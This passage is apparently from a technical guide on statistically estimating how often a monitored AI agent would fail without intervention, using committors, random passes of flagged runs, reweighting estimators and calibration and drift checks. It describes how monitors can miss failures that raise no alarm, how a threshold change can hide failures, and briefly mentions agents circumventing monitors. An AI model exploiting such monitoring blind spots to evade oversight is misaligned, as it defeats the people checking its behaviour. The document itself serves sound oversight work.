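*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a way to use both kinds of label. The operator takes the judged failure rate of the stopped runs and adds the average error that the judge makes on runs with known endings:

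estimate = judged rate of stopped runs + (true rate − judged rate) among passed runs.

On average, the judge labels 59% of the 43 passed runs as failures, but 70% of them fail. The correction is therefore 0.11, which raises the estimate from 0.59 to 0.70. When every flagged run has the same pass probability, this method is essentially the doubly robust estimator with the judge's verdict as the prediction. If the pass probability varies with the score, each passed run needs its usual weight.

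The standard error is now 0.066, only slightly below the 0.070 from the true outcomes alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) improves on this by weighting the labels from the copy according to how well they predict the true outcomes. The best weight here is about 0.55, which lowers the standard error to 0.055. Getting that precision from true outcomes alone would take about 70 passes instead of 43, and so about 19 more failures.

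The passed runs must be representative of the runs the operator wants to correct. Suppose the known endings come from last quarter, when flagged runs failed less often. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can then be biased even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stays valid in that case, which can justify its larger standard error. Neither method is safe if the judge's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

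The same correction works for continuations in a copy. *PERRY* (2025) extends the approach to simulated trajectories and corrects them with real ones. Suppose copies of the runs stopped at state 7 fail 60% of the time instead of 70% because the simulated users are too helpful. Comparing the copies with the passed runs would, on average, add the missing ten points.

But a copy started from state 7 doesn't help predict which of the real runs will fail, since they all have the same committor. The corrected estimate is therefore no more precise than the 43 true outcomes alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which gives formulas for how many true labels a study needs, reaches the same result for uninformative predictions. Continuations improve precision only when the failing share varies between flagged runs. The uncorrected result from the copies is more precise only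 because it doesn't account for their possible bias. With 43 passes, a bias of ten points is less than one and a half standard errors, so the operator could easily miss it.

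## Estimating the failure rate of a monitored system

An operator often has to report the share of all runs that would fail if nobody intervened. A monitored log contains everything needed to estimate this share except the committor at the alarm, which is the probability that a run would fail from that point without intervention. The operator can estimate this probability by letting a random subset of alarmed runs continue, or by running copies from the alarm state without intervening.

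### From the committor to a rate

Along an undisturbed run, the committor stays constant on average. This also holds if we look at each run at a moment of our choosing, as long as the choice depends only on what has happened so far (the *optional stopping theorem*). For the same reason, a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. In the walk, the committor starts at 0.3. When a run first reaches 0 or 7, its committor is 0 with probability 4/7 and 0.7 with probability 3/7, which again averages 0.3.

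An alarm is a permissible moment to look, because the monitor sees only the past. Take each run at its first alarm, or at its ending if it never raises one. The committor is then 1 for runs that failed without an alarm, 0 for runs that finished safely without one, and q of the alarm state for the rest. Averaging gives

F = u + αc,

where F is the failure rate without a monitor, u is the probability of failing with no alarm, α is the probability of an alarm, and c is the mean committor at the first alarm. In the walk, F = 0 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3.

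The theorem requires choosing the moment using only the past, so it doesn't apply to a dashboard that shows the highest committor each run reached. Nobody knows which moment was the peak until the run has ended. In the unmonitored walk, the average peak is 0.63, more than twice the failure rate.

The identity holds even if the record of the state is incomplete, provided that c is the share of alarmed runs that would fail. Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009) make this point about a similar formula in chemistry in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*. They multiply the rate at which trajectories cross a first surface by the probability that such a trajectory goes on to B. This requires no Markov assumption, because the probability refers to trajectories that reached the surface with their actual histories. An operator can calculate failures per day in the same way. If 60 runs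 a day raise an alarm and 70% of them would fail, the monitor prevents 42 failures a day, however many other runs there are.

### Equal flux through every surface

Transition path theory arrives at the same result by counting the runs that are on their way to failure. In the walk, every failing run has to pass through each state from 4 to 9 before it reaches 10. For 1,000 unmonitored runs:

| State | Runs that reach it | Committor | Runs that reach it and fail |
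|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 750 | 0.4 | 300 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 7 | 429 | 0.7 | 300 |
| 9 | 333 | 0.9 | 300 |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

The product is the same in every row because a trajectory that reaches a later surface must have crossed the earlier one for the first time at exactly one moment, as *A Novel Path Sampling Method for the Calculation of Rate Constants* notes in an appendix.

The *reactive flux* is the net number of failing runs that cross a surface separating A from B. Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that it is the same for every such surface. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (2021) shows that the flux into any intermediate state equals the flux out of it, so the total flux out of A equals the total flux into B. Helfmann and colleagues also define these flows for processes that run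 for a limited time, which is closer to an agent with a step budget.

The count must be net because runs turn back. *Galerkin Approximation of Dynamical Quantities using Trajectory Data* (2018) counts a crossing in one direction as +1 and in the other as −1. In the walk, a failing run steps from 7 to 8 an average of 2.4 times and back 1.4 times, so the net count is one per failing run.

On a monitored log, testing a fitted committor for equal flux can't detect a wrong value at the alarm. For example, if the fit has 0.5 at state 7 instead of 0.7, every value below state 7 is too low by the same factor. The flux is still equal, at 214 through each of states 4, 5 and 7, but the implied failure rate of 0.21 is wrong.

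### What the failure count measures

The log gives α directly, but it gives u only if someone notices the failures that raised no alarm. If the monitor stops every alarmed run, the log contains no information about c, and only the worst-case bounds, u and u + α, remain.

The number of failures in the log estimates the residual risk, which is the failure rate with the monitor in place. There are no failures in 1,000 monitored runs of the walk, so the residual risk is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by an exact calculation. Without the monitor, the agent would fail in 30% of runs. An agent with a committor of 0.01 at the alarm would fail in only 0.4% of unmonitored runs, yet it could produce the same log. Similarly, the several weeks without serious circumvention that OpenAI reported are evidence about the model and its monitor together.

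The number of alarms is no substitute for an estimate of the failure rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that screens agents' interactions. It records how often the system allows and blocks them, but warns that these figures do not estimate its false-positive or false-negative rates. Estimating those rates requires examples with known labels or independently judged samples.

### Three estimates from 1,000 runs

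In the earlier trial, with a pass probability of 0.1 and one draw per run, 1,000 runs of the walk gave 429 alarms, 43 passes and 30 failures.

The first estimate is the weighted count, or Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each recorded failure counts ten times, so the estimate is 300/1,000 = 0.30. A run produces a recorded failure with probability 3/7 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.03, so the number of recorded failures has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 5.4. Each recorded failure adds 0.01 to the estimate, so the standard error is 0.054.

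The identity gives another estimate from the same log. The alarm rate times the failing share among the passes is 429/1,000 × 30/43 = 0.30. The standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57/1,000) = 0.016 for the alarm rate (3.7% of its value) and √(0.7 × 0.3/43) = 0.070 for the failing share (10% of its value). When two independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add, so the product has a relative error of 10.6% and a standard error of 0.032.

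With 1,000 unmonitored runs, the operator would simply count failures, and the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000) = 0.014.

The weighted count is a worse estimate than the product because multiplying by ten amounts to estimating the number of alarms from the 43 passes, even though the log records that number exactly. If 53 runs happened to pass instead of 43, and 37 of them failed, the weighted count would rise to 0.37. The product would stay at 0.30, because 37/53 is still 0.70. Chance variation in the number of passes accounts for about 65% of the weighted count's variance.

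In a more extreme example from Khan and Ugander's *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021), ten outcomes all equal 1. One of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being observed, and each of the others has a 50% chance. If four of the others are observed, the weighted count gives 0.8. If the unlikely one is observed too, the estimate jumps to about 10,000.

A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which gives the *Hájek estimator*. In their example it returns exactly 1. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that it generally has a smaller variance than the weighted count, though not always. In the walk, its standard error is 0.040:

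| Method | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted count | 1,000 monitored | 0.054 |
| Weighted count divided by total weight | 1,000 monitored | 0.040 |
| Alarm rate × failing share among passes | 1,000 monitored | 0.032 |
| Simple count | 1,000 unmonitored | 0.014 |

Khan and Ugander study a family of estimators whose denominator is (1 − λ) times the number of runs plus λ times the sum of the weights. Setting λ = 0 gives the weighted count, and λ = 1 gives the Hájek estimator. The best λ exceeds 1 when cases with high outcomes are the least likely to be observed, as is usually true with a monitor. In the walk, the best λ is 7/3. Their method estimates the best λ from the data. When all alarmed runs have the same pass probability, the formula simplifies to the observed share of runs that fail without an alarm, plus the alarm rate times the share of passes that fail, which an operator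 can calculate with two divisions and a multiplication.

Matching the precision of 1,000 unmonitored runs would take about 4,900 monitored runs at this pass probability. These would produce about 146 failures, compared with 300 in the unmonitored runs. Adding monitored runs without passes would barely improve the precision, since 88% of the product's variance comes from the 43 passes.

The simple product is valid only if every alarmed run has the same pass probability. Suppose the two kinds of alarmed run from earlier sections, which fail with probability 0.5 and 0.9, have pass probabilities of 15.5% and 6.9%. The failing share among all passes is then 0.62 instead of 0.70, because the milder runs are overrepresented, and the product gives 0.27. The operator should multiply within each band of scores and add the results.

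These standard errors also assume that the runs are independent. If the 43 passes came from ten tasks, and runs of the same task always ended the same way, the 43 passes would contain no more information than ten.

### Failures that raise no alarm

In the walk, u is 0 because every failing run passes through state 7. A real agent can fail without raising an alarm. For example, it could leak a password in a run that the log may record as a safe finish. Random passes don't correct this, because they include only runs that raised an alarm.

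The silent term can easily be the larger one. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs raise an alarm, and passes show that 30% of those would fail, so αc is 0.3%. People then check 300 randomly chosen silent runs, meaning runs that raised no alarm, and find no failures. If 1% of silent runs failed, 300 checks would find no failures about 5% of the time, so the checks can only put u below about 1%. The total failure rate could therefore be about 1.3%, with most of the failures in silent runs. Lowering the limit on u to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

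The operator can check a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold, weighting each checked run by the inverse of its chance of selection. Some runs with very low scores still need checking, because they will include any failures that the monitor doesn't detect at all.

### No failures among the passes

If none of the 43 passes fails, both the weighted count and the product give 0, and the usual formulas give a standard error of 0 as well. The operator needs an exact bound instead. If the committor at the alarm were c, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − c)⁴³. This is 5% when

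c = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 0.067,

so 0.067 is the upper limit with 95% confidence. With the alarm rate at 3/7, the failure rate would be below 0.029. A single failure among the 43 would raise the limit on c to 0.106.

That calculation treats the alarm rate as known. Bounding F directly avoids this assumption. A run that would fail if left alone has at least a one in ten chance of producing a recorded failure, so each run produces one with probability at least F/10. Seeing no recorded failures in 1,000 runs puts that probability below 0.0030, and F below 0.030. The bound also covers failures that raise no alarm, provided someone would notice them.

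One hundred unmonitored runs without a failure would give the same bound. If p is the pass probability, N monitored runs with no recorded failures give about the same bound as pN unmonitored runs without a failure. If p varies with the score, the bound is guaranteed only when calculated with the lowest value of p. If that value is 2%, the upper bound on F after 1,000 monitored runs with no recorded failures would be as high as 0.15.

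If 1% of runs raise an alarm, an operator who wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs has to show that c is below 0.01. Under the exact bound, that takes 299 passes without a failure, or about 299,000 runs at a pass probability of 0.1. Showing that u is below one in 10,000 for the silent runs would take about 30,000 checks without a failure. The monitor concentrates part of the risk in a few runs that take little work to study, but it does not reduce the work of showing that the rest are safe.

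### Several alarms in one run

The identity uses the first alarm in each run. If a monitor re-arms when a run drops below 7 and logs later alarms without acting on them, it raises about 120 alarms across the 43 passed runs. Dividing the 30 failures by 120 gives 0.25, which is the one-pass risk. Multiplying that by the share of runs with an alarm gives a failure rate of 0.11 instead of 0.30.

Overestimating the number of failures is just as easy. If the same monitor logged alarms without intervening, it would log 1,200 in 1,000 runs of the walk. Multiplying 1,200 by 0.7, the committor at each alarm, gives 840 failures, which is too many because a run that alarms three times and then fails is counted three times. Allen and colleagues describe a similar error in transition state theory, an older method in chemistry that treats every crossing of a surface as a completed reaction and so needs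 a correction factor below 1.

The number of failures can be estimated from either first alarms or all alarms, as long as each count is multiplied by the matching probability. Of the 429 first alarms, 70% eventually lead to failure. Of all 1,200 alarms, 25% lead to failure before another alarm. Both calculations give about 300 failures.

Alarms at successive levels of danger can reduce the computation needed for the estimate. Forward flux sampling can use these levels to split the path to B into stages. It saves the system's state whenever a trajectory reaches the next level, then starts new trajectories from the saved states. The failure probability is the product of the stage probabilities. If a share s of the n trajectories in a stage succeeds, that stage adds approximately (1 − s)/(sn) to the squared relative error.

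Suppose an agent fails in one run in 1,000, and a run must pass through three stages to fail, with one in ten of the runs that start each stage completing it. With 1,000 trajectories per stage, the estimated failure rate has a relative error of about 16%. Getting the same precision from complete runs would take about 37,000 of them. An operator could run the stages from copies of alarmed runs, although differences between a copy and the real environment could affect the estimate.

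The formula assumes that trajectories in different stages are uncorrelated, which is doubtful when many of them start from the same few saved states. Allen and colleagues report that their predictions of the method's efficiency matched simulations of a simple particle very well but were off by up to a factor of ten for a model of a genetic switch, where such correlations are more likely.

### A rate across a change of threshold

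Moving the alarm changes u, α and c but not F. If an operator moves the alarm in the walk from 7 to 8, the alarm rate falls from 0.43 to 0.375 and the failing share among passes rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The first change might make the agent look safer and the second might make it look more dangerous, but the product of the two quantities stays at 0.30.

It is safest to estimate F separately for each threshold and average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Pooling the raw counts can bias the estimate if the pass probability also changed. Suppose the operator instead lowers the alarm from 7 to 5 and raises the pass probability from 10% to 50%, because runs that reach 5 are less dangerous. With 1,000 runs under each setting, the log contains 1,029 alarms, 343 passes and 180 failures. The pooled product is 0.51 × 0.52, or 0.27, although each period separately gives 0.30.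 Most of the passes come from the period with the lower alarm, so they understate how dangerous the earlier alarms were. Weighting the two separate estimates by their precision gives an average of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.016.

Changing the threshold is much more misleading when silent failures go undetected. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, through a monitor that raises an alarm when the agent's actions become too repetitive. At a threshold of 0.750, the monitor caught 85.2% of the failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. At 0.957, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures.

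The recordings had known outcomes, so the true failure rate was the same at both settings. In the identity, the stricter alarm condition raised c from 0.864 to 1 and moved most of the failures from αc into u. An operator who could see only the failures that followed an alarm would report that the failure rate had fallen by 87%, even with a perfect estimate of αc at both settings.

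## Checking a retrained committor

A reviewer who did not fit the retrained committor will often get a single score, which measures how well its predictions match the runs with recorded outcomes. This score can be excellent even when interventions have badly biased the committor, and a correct committor can score poorly.

In the walk with a perfect monitor, a model that predicts 0 everywhere is right about all 571 recorded endings. With the monitor that misses one alarmed run in five, a committor fitted after dropping the stopped runs gives 0.09 at the start. This matches the recorded failure rate, so the true value of 0.30 looks more than three times too high when checked against the recorded endings.

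### The worst model had the best score

Chien and colleagues measured the same gap in eight simulated lending markets. They started with the biased data described earlier, in which nobody from a minority group had repaid a loan. The lender used a logistic regression to predict repayment and approved applicants with a predicted probability above 0.5. In each of 12 periods, 100 new people applied alongside those refused earlier, and the lender retrained the model.

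In one market, one of the model's features was only a stand-in for a real cause of repayment. The results there, averaged over ten repetitions, were:

| System | AUROC on recorded outcomes | AUROC on an unbiased sample | Share of the group approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased start, retraining only | 0.799 | 0.679 | 0.3% |
| Biased start, 1% of refusals approved at random | 0.786 | 0.739 | 14.9% |
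| Unbiased start | 0.782 | 0.776 | 59.8% |

Ranking the three systems by their recorded outcomes reverses their true order. The random approvals improved the model but lowered the score the lender could see. In all eight markets, the system that only retrained had a higher recorded AUROC than true AUROC. Retraining alone didn't end the exclusion in any of them. The lender approved at most 2.7% of the group, compared with at least 33.5% after an unbiased start.

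Chien and colleagues also found that measures of calibration and uncertainty differed little between the recorded outcomes and an unbiased sample. Replacing AUROC with a calibration test therefore doesn't help if the test uses the same selected cases.

Even on unbiased data, AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't detect predictions that are all too high or too low by the same factor. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a credit model whose ranking was intact but whose probabilities were on the wrong scale. The paper recommends checking several signals and deciding in advance how to interpret them.

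### Calibration on passes kept out of training

The most direct check uses flagged runs that were randomly selected to continue. The evaluator groups these runs by predicted committor and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its runs that failed. If every run in a group had the same probability of being selected, the evaluator doesn't need to weight the runs.

The runs used to check the committor should be separate from those used to train it, choose between versions of it or set the threshold. The easiest way to ensure this is to assign each pass to training or checking at the time of the draw.

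Suppose we can check all 43 passes from 1,000 runs of the walk, and 30 fail. A committor of 0.5 at state 7 predicts 21.5 failures with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the observed count is 2.6 standard deviations too high. A committor of 0.6 predicts 25.8 failures, so 30 would be unremarkable. If the true value is 0.7, detecting the error in a committor of 0.6 four times in five would take about 180 passes, of which about 126 would fail.

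The same passes also test the committor above the threshold. On average, 38 of the 43 reach state 8, 33 reach state 9, and 30 fail. The failure fractions, 30/38 from state 8 and 30/33 from state 9, agree with 0.8 and 0.9. But all three comparisons share the same 30 failures, so they aren't independent tests.

The check can miss rare kinds of run. If one kind accounts for 1% of alarms, the chance that none of the 43 passes includes it is about two in three. The check also takes as long as failures take to come to light, and an evaluator may be tempted to look after every new outcome. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% test after each pass will eventually reject a correct committor. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) avoids this by using a small random sample of delayed labels to compute an upper bound on current risk that stays valid however often someone looks.

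### Drift before the alarm

A second check doesn't require knowing how the runs end. The true committor stays constant on average up to the first alarm, so the evaluator can apply the retrained committor to new runs and check that its average change from each step to the next is zero over that period.

In the walk, a committor fitted after dropping stopped runs fails this check badly. When the monitor misses one alarmed run in five, the fitted committor is 0.23, 0.38 and 0.70 at states 5, 6 and 7. A run at 6 moves to 5 or 7 with equal probability, so the average prediction after the step is 0.47, a rise of 0.08. Over whole runs, the average prediction rises from 0.09 at the start to 0.30 at the first alarm or safe ending. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of that rise is only about 0.01.

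The check needs to include the stopped runs, because leaving them out repeats the mistake the check is meant to find. Among only the 657 runs with recorded endings, the faulty committor shows no drift, while the correct one falls from 0.30 to an average of 0.09.

Upward drift in some states can also cancel downward drift in others in an overall average. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests how language models revise their beliefs while reasoning, addresses this by regressing each change in belief on the belief before it. The slope should be zero. For the faulty committor in the walk, the slope is positive because the average rise grows from 0.008 at state 3 to 0.03 at state 5 and 0.08 at state 6.

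But the drift check doesn't test the level of the predictions, since c · i/7 satisfies the one-step equation for every c. The correct committor passes with c = 0.7, but so do a model that labels every stopped run a failure (c = 1) and one that predicts 0 everywhere (c = 0). Economists know the zero-drift condition from forecasting. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a result by Nordhaus that forecast revisions average zero if each forecast is unbiased and uses the information in all earlier ones. The converse doesn't hold before the alarm, because revisions also average zero when every forecast is too low by the same factor.

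Following random passes beyond the alarm can show that the estimated level is wrong before those runs end. With safe labels and the same imperfect monitor, the refit gives 0.12 at state 6, 0.14 at state 7 and 0.80 at state 8. The average prediction one step after state 7 is therefore 0.46. This is 0.32 above the prediction at state 7, and 43 passes would show the difference clearly.

Even without interventions, a committor fitted to complete runs can drift if the recorded state omits something relevant. The evaluator can repeat the check on runs recorded before the monitor existed, since the monitor can't have caused any drift in those. A committor trained on individual steps also needs new runs for this check, because training already pushed the average change towards zero on the runs it used.

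### Comparison with the last unmonitored committor

If the operator kept the last committor fitted before the monitor was switched on, the evaluator can apply both versions to the same states. In the walk with one miss in five, the ratio of new to old depends on what the operator did with the stopped runs:

| Treatment of stopped runs | Ratio at state 3 | Ratio at state 6 | Ratio at state 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
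| Labelled safe | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dropped | 0.30 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Labelled failure | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

A constant ratio points to a wrong value at the alarm, and a ratio that approaches 1 towards the alarm points to dropped runs.

This comparison is valid only while the agent and its tasks are unchanged. An update that made the agent better at recovering from state 7 would also multiply every value below the alarm by a constant, and the new committor should then differ from the old one. The old committor also has sampling error, which matters if it came from a few hundred runs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence what they predict, lists a method, CB-PDD, for detecting whether a model or something else caused a shift in the model's data. If the monitor stops every flagged run, the evaluator needs to let some new flagged runs continue to tell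 whether the monitor or something else caused the difference.

### Watching calibration when treatment changes outcomes

So far, the evaluator has checked one committor at one time. An operator also needs to know when a committor that was once correct no longer is. Hospitals have the same problem with risk models, because doctors treat the patients a model flags.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied whether a hospital can monitor a risk model using only the patients who got no extra treatment. The overall error rate among these patients is a bad signal because it changes whenever doctors treat a different mix of patients. In one simulation, the only change was that doctors began to follow the model more closely, yet a chart of the error rate raised far more false alarms than it should have.

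Feng and colleagues instead tracked calibration, which compares untreated patients only with others who had the same predicted risk. Their chart adds up the departures from the initial calibration, starting from every possible moment of change, and signals when the largest sum crosses a limit. It is valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would do without treatment.
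- The untreated patients differ from others with the same prediction, but the difference stays constant over time.

The second condition is useful for agents whose flagged runs go to a reviewer. In the earlier example, the runs the reviewer passed failed 55% of the time, although the average for all flagged runs was 70%. If that 15-point gap stays fixed, a rise from 55% to 65% among passed runs means the true figure has risen from 70% to 80%. The chart would show the change but not the correct level.

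The gap may change over time. When Feng and colleagues made the selection bias change at the same time as the patients' risk, in a way that partly hid the change in risk, the chart's chance of detecting that change fell by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely in a hospital, but it seems more likely with agents, since a model update can change both the agent's behaviour and the reviewers' confidence in it on the same day.

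They also simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This hardly affected detection when risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, but caused long delays when risk changed most among high-risk patients. A monitor that stops every flagged run is more extreme because it leaves no untreated cases above the threshold. Feng and colleagues suggest randomization in such situations, where it is ethical.

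Retraining can correct a model's calibration after a change in risk, but it can also make the change harder to detect. After a large change, the chart took a median of 80 more observations to signal when the model was being retrained than when it wasn't. After a small change, the chart signalled less than half the time with retraining, often because retraining had already fixed the calibration.

In a test on records of 2,434 surgical patients, the chart was used to monitor a model that predicts nausea after an operation. When the model was left unchanged, the chart signalled in late 2020, and the shift seemed to have begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the model was retrained after every ten observations, the chart detected no loss of calibration. Retraining used 40% of the data and monitoring used the other 60%, because the chart's guarantee fails if the outcomes used for monitoring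 are also used to retrain the model.

Each patient in these studies gets one prediction and one treatment decision, but an agent's run may pass many checks and still be stopped later. The closest equivalent is to include each passed run in the chart once, using the predicted committor at its first alarm.

The follow-up, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compared several charts for a model that predicts hospital readmission. Extra care for the patients the model flags makes its predictions of readmission look less reliable than they are, and its predictions of no readmission look more reliable because the patients who go without extra care are mostly low-risk.

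A chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but among the slowest in other simulations. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, the best tested for overconfident predictions in any of several subgroups. Randomizing treatment sped up detection of changes in outcomes under the treatment doctors seldom chose, but slowed detection of changes under the more common one. For an agent monitor, the seldom-chosen option is letting a flagged run continue, so randomization should help most in detecting changes in the outcomes of flagged runs that continue.

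### Choosing between two committors with a randomized trial

An operator may have two candidate committors and a trial in which a random share of runs received an intervention. The runs without the intervention give an unbiased AUROC for each candidate, but using only those runs discards the data from the rest of the trial. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives a method for using both groups.

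The naive approach computes an AUROC in each group and averages the two according to group size. Let π be the share of runs that got the intervention, μ₀ and μ₁ the failure rates without and with it, and τ = μ₁ − μ₀. The naive estimate then differs from the true AUROC by

βσ − αδ, with β = π/[μ₁(1 − μ₁)] and α = πτ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁)/[μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

Here δ is the model's true AUROC minus 0.5, and σ is the covariance between a run's rank under the model and the intervention's effect on that run. If the intervention prevents most failures in the runs the model ranks highest, σ is negative and the model looks worse than it is.

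The two equally common kinds of flagged run from earlier sections fail with probability 0.5 and 0.9. A score that separates them has a true AUROC of 0.74. Suppose half the runs get a warning that cuts failures among the more dangerous kind from 0.9 to 0.1 and doesn't affect the others. Then μ₀ = 0.7 and μ₁ = 0.3, so α = 0, β = 2.4 and σ = −0.1. The naive estimate is 0.50, the same as for a random score. A rival score with a true AUROC of 0.6, whose ranking was unrelated to the warning's effect, would still be estimated at 0.6, so the naive comparison would favor it.

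Chen and colleagues show that the naive method picks the wrong model if the winner's estimated lead is smaller than β times the amount by which its σ exceeds the loser's. In the example, the rival's lead is 0.10, which is less than β times the difference in σ, which is 0.24.

The correction, *nuisance parameter weighting*, reweights the runs that got the intervention to resemble two groups: runs that would have failed without it and runs that would not. It calculates the weights in two ways and averages the resulting AUROCs. The first uses a model of the failure probability without the intervention, fitted to the untreated group. The second starts from the outcomes in the treated group and removes the estimated effect of the intervention. The final figure combines this average with the AUROC from the untreated group.

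One test of model ranking used records of 15,806 patients with urinary infections. A laboratory had tested each infection against two antibiotics, so the outcome under either treatment was known. Ranking 31 prediction models with naive pooling was less accurate than ranking them on the untreated group alone. The weighted method was more accurate than using the untreated group alone in samples of up to 1,000 patients, and its advantage shrank as the samples grew.

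The paper also uses data from a real trial of 1,518 patients, some of whom got a phone call after leaving hospital, to test whether a newer model predicted readmission better than the hospital's existing index. To detect the improvement 80% of the time, the standard method needed more than 1,000 patients, naive pooling needed close to 500, and the weighted method needed 200. These figures come from resampling one trial, and the weighted method depends on how well its two supporting models fit.

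For agents, the method suits interventions that let a run continue, such as a warning or a review of a tool call. A monitor that halts runs produces no outcomes in the treated group, so the second way of weighting adds no information. The first can still give stopped runs fractional labels from a model fitted to random passes. That model must not be the committor under test, because the committor would then be tested against its own predictions. The result is an AUROC, which measures only ranking, so the winning committor still needs a calibration check.

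### Symptoms and the tests that separate their causes

Some symptoms, such as a dip in the refitted committor above the alarm threshold, appear only in agents that can fail without triggering an alarm first. Suppose runs with a score of 0.6 are below the threshold and fail 60% of the time, while runs with a score of 0.8 are above it and would fail 80% of the time, but the monitor stops four in five of these higher-scoring runs. If the operator labels the stopped runs safe, the refit gives 0.60 below the threshold and 0.16 above it. In the walk, every failing run must reach the alarm threshold first, so the false labels lower the values on both sides and the dip doesn't appear.

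A real dip is also possible, for example if the score overrates an agent that keeps retrying a blocked command. Most symptoms likewise have an innocent explanation, so an evaluator needs a test whose result differs between the two:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms vanish after retraining | Stopped runs labelled safe or dropped; a safer agent | Before using the refit, check it on held-out passes from the old alarm. Few of them fail if the agent is safer. |
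| The alarm creeps towards the start of runs | Stopped runs labelled failures; a more dangerous agent | Measure the failing share of passes at each new alarm. With false labels it falls, in the walk from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.4. With a more dangerous agent it stays near the threshold. |
| Predicted risk dips just above the threshold | Stopped runs labelled safe; a score that misranks states | Compare random passes just above the threshold with runs just below it. A real dip appears in the outcomes too. |
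| Predictions rise on average before any alarm | Stopped runs dropped; an incomplete record of the state | Refit on complete runs from before the monitor and repeat the drift check there. Drift from an incomplete record remains. |
| Every value below the alarm has changed by the same factor | A wrong value at the alarm; a change in how the agent behaves after it | Draw new random passes and compare their failing share with both committors. |
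| Predictions fall just before the monitor steps in | A log that omits blocked actions; a poorly fitted committor | Restore the blocked actions to the log and repeat the drift check. |
| Sessions released by reviewers fail less often than predicted | Reviewers who know more than the log; a committor that is too high | Make a random draw before any review and check calibration on those passes. |
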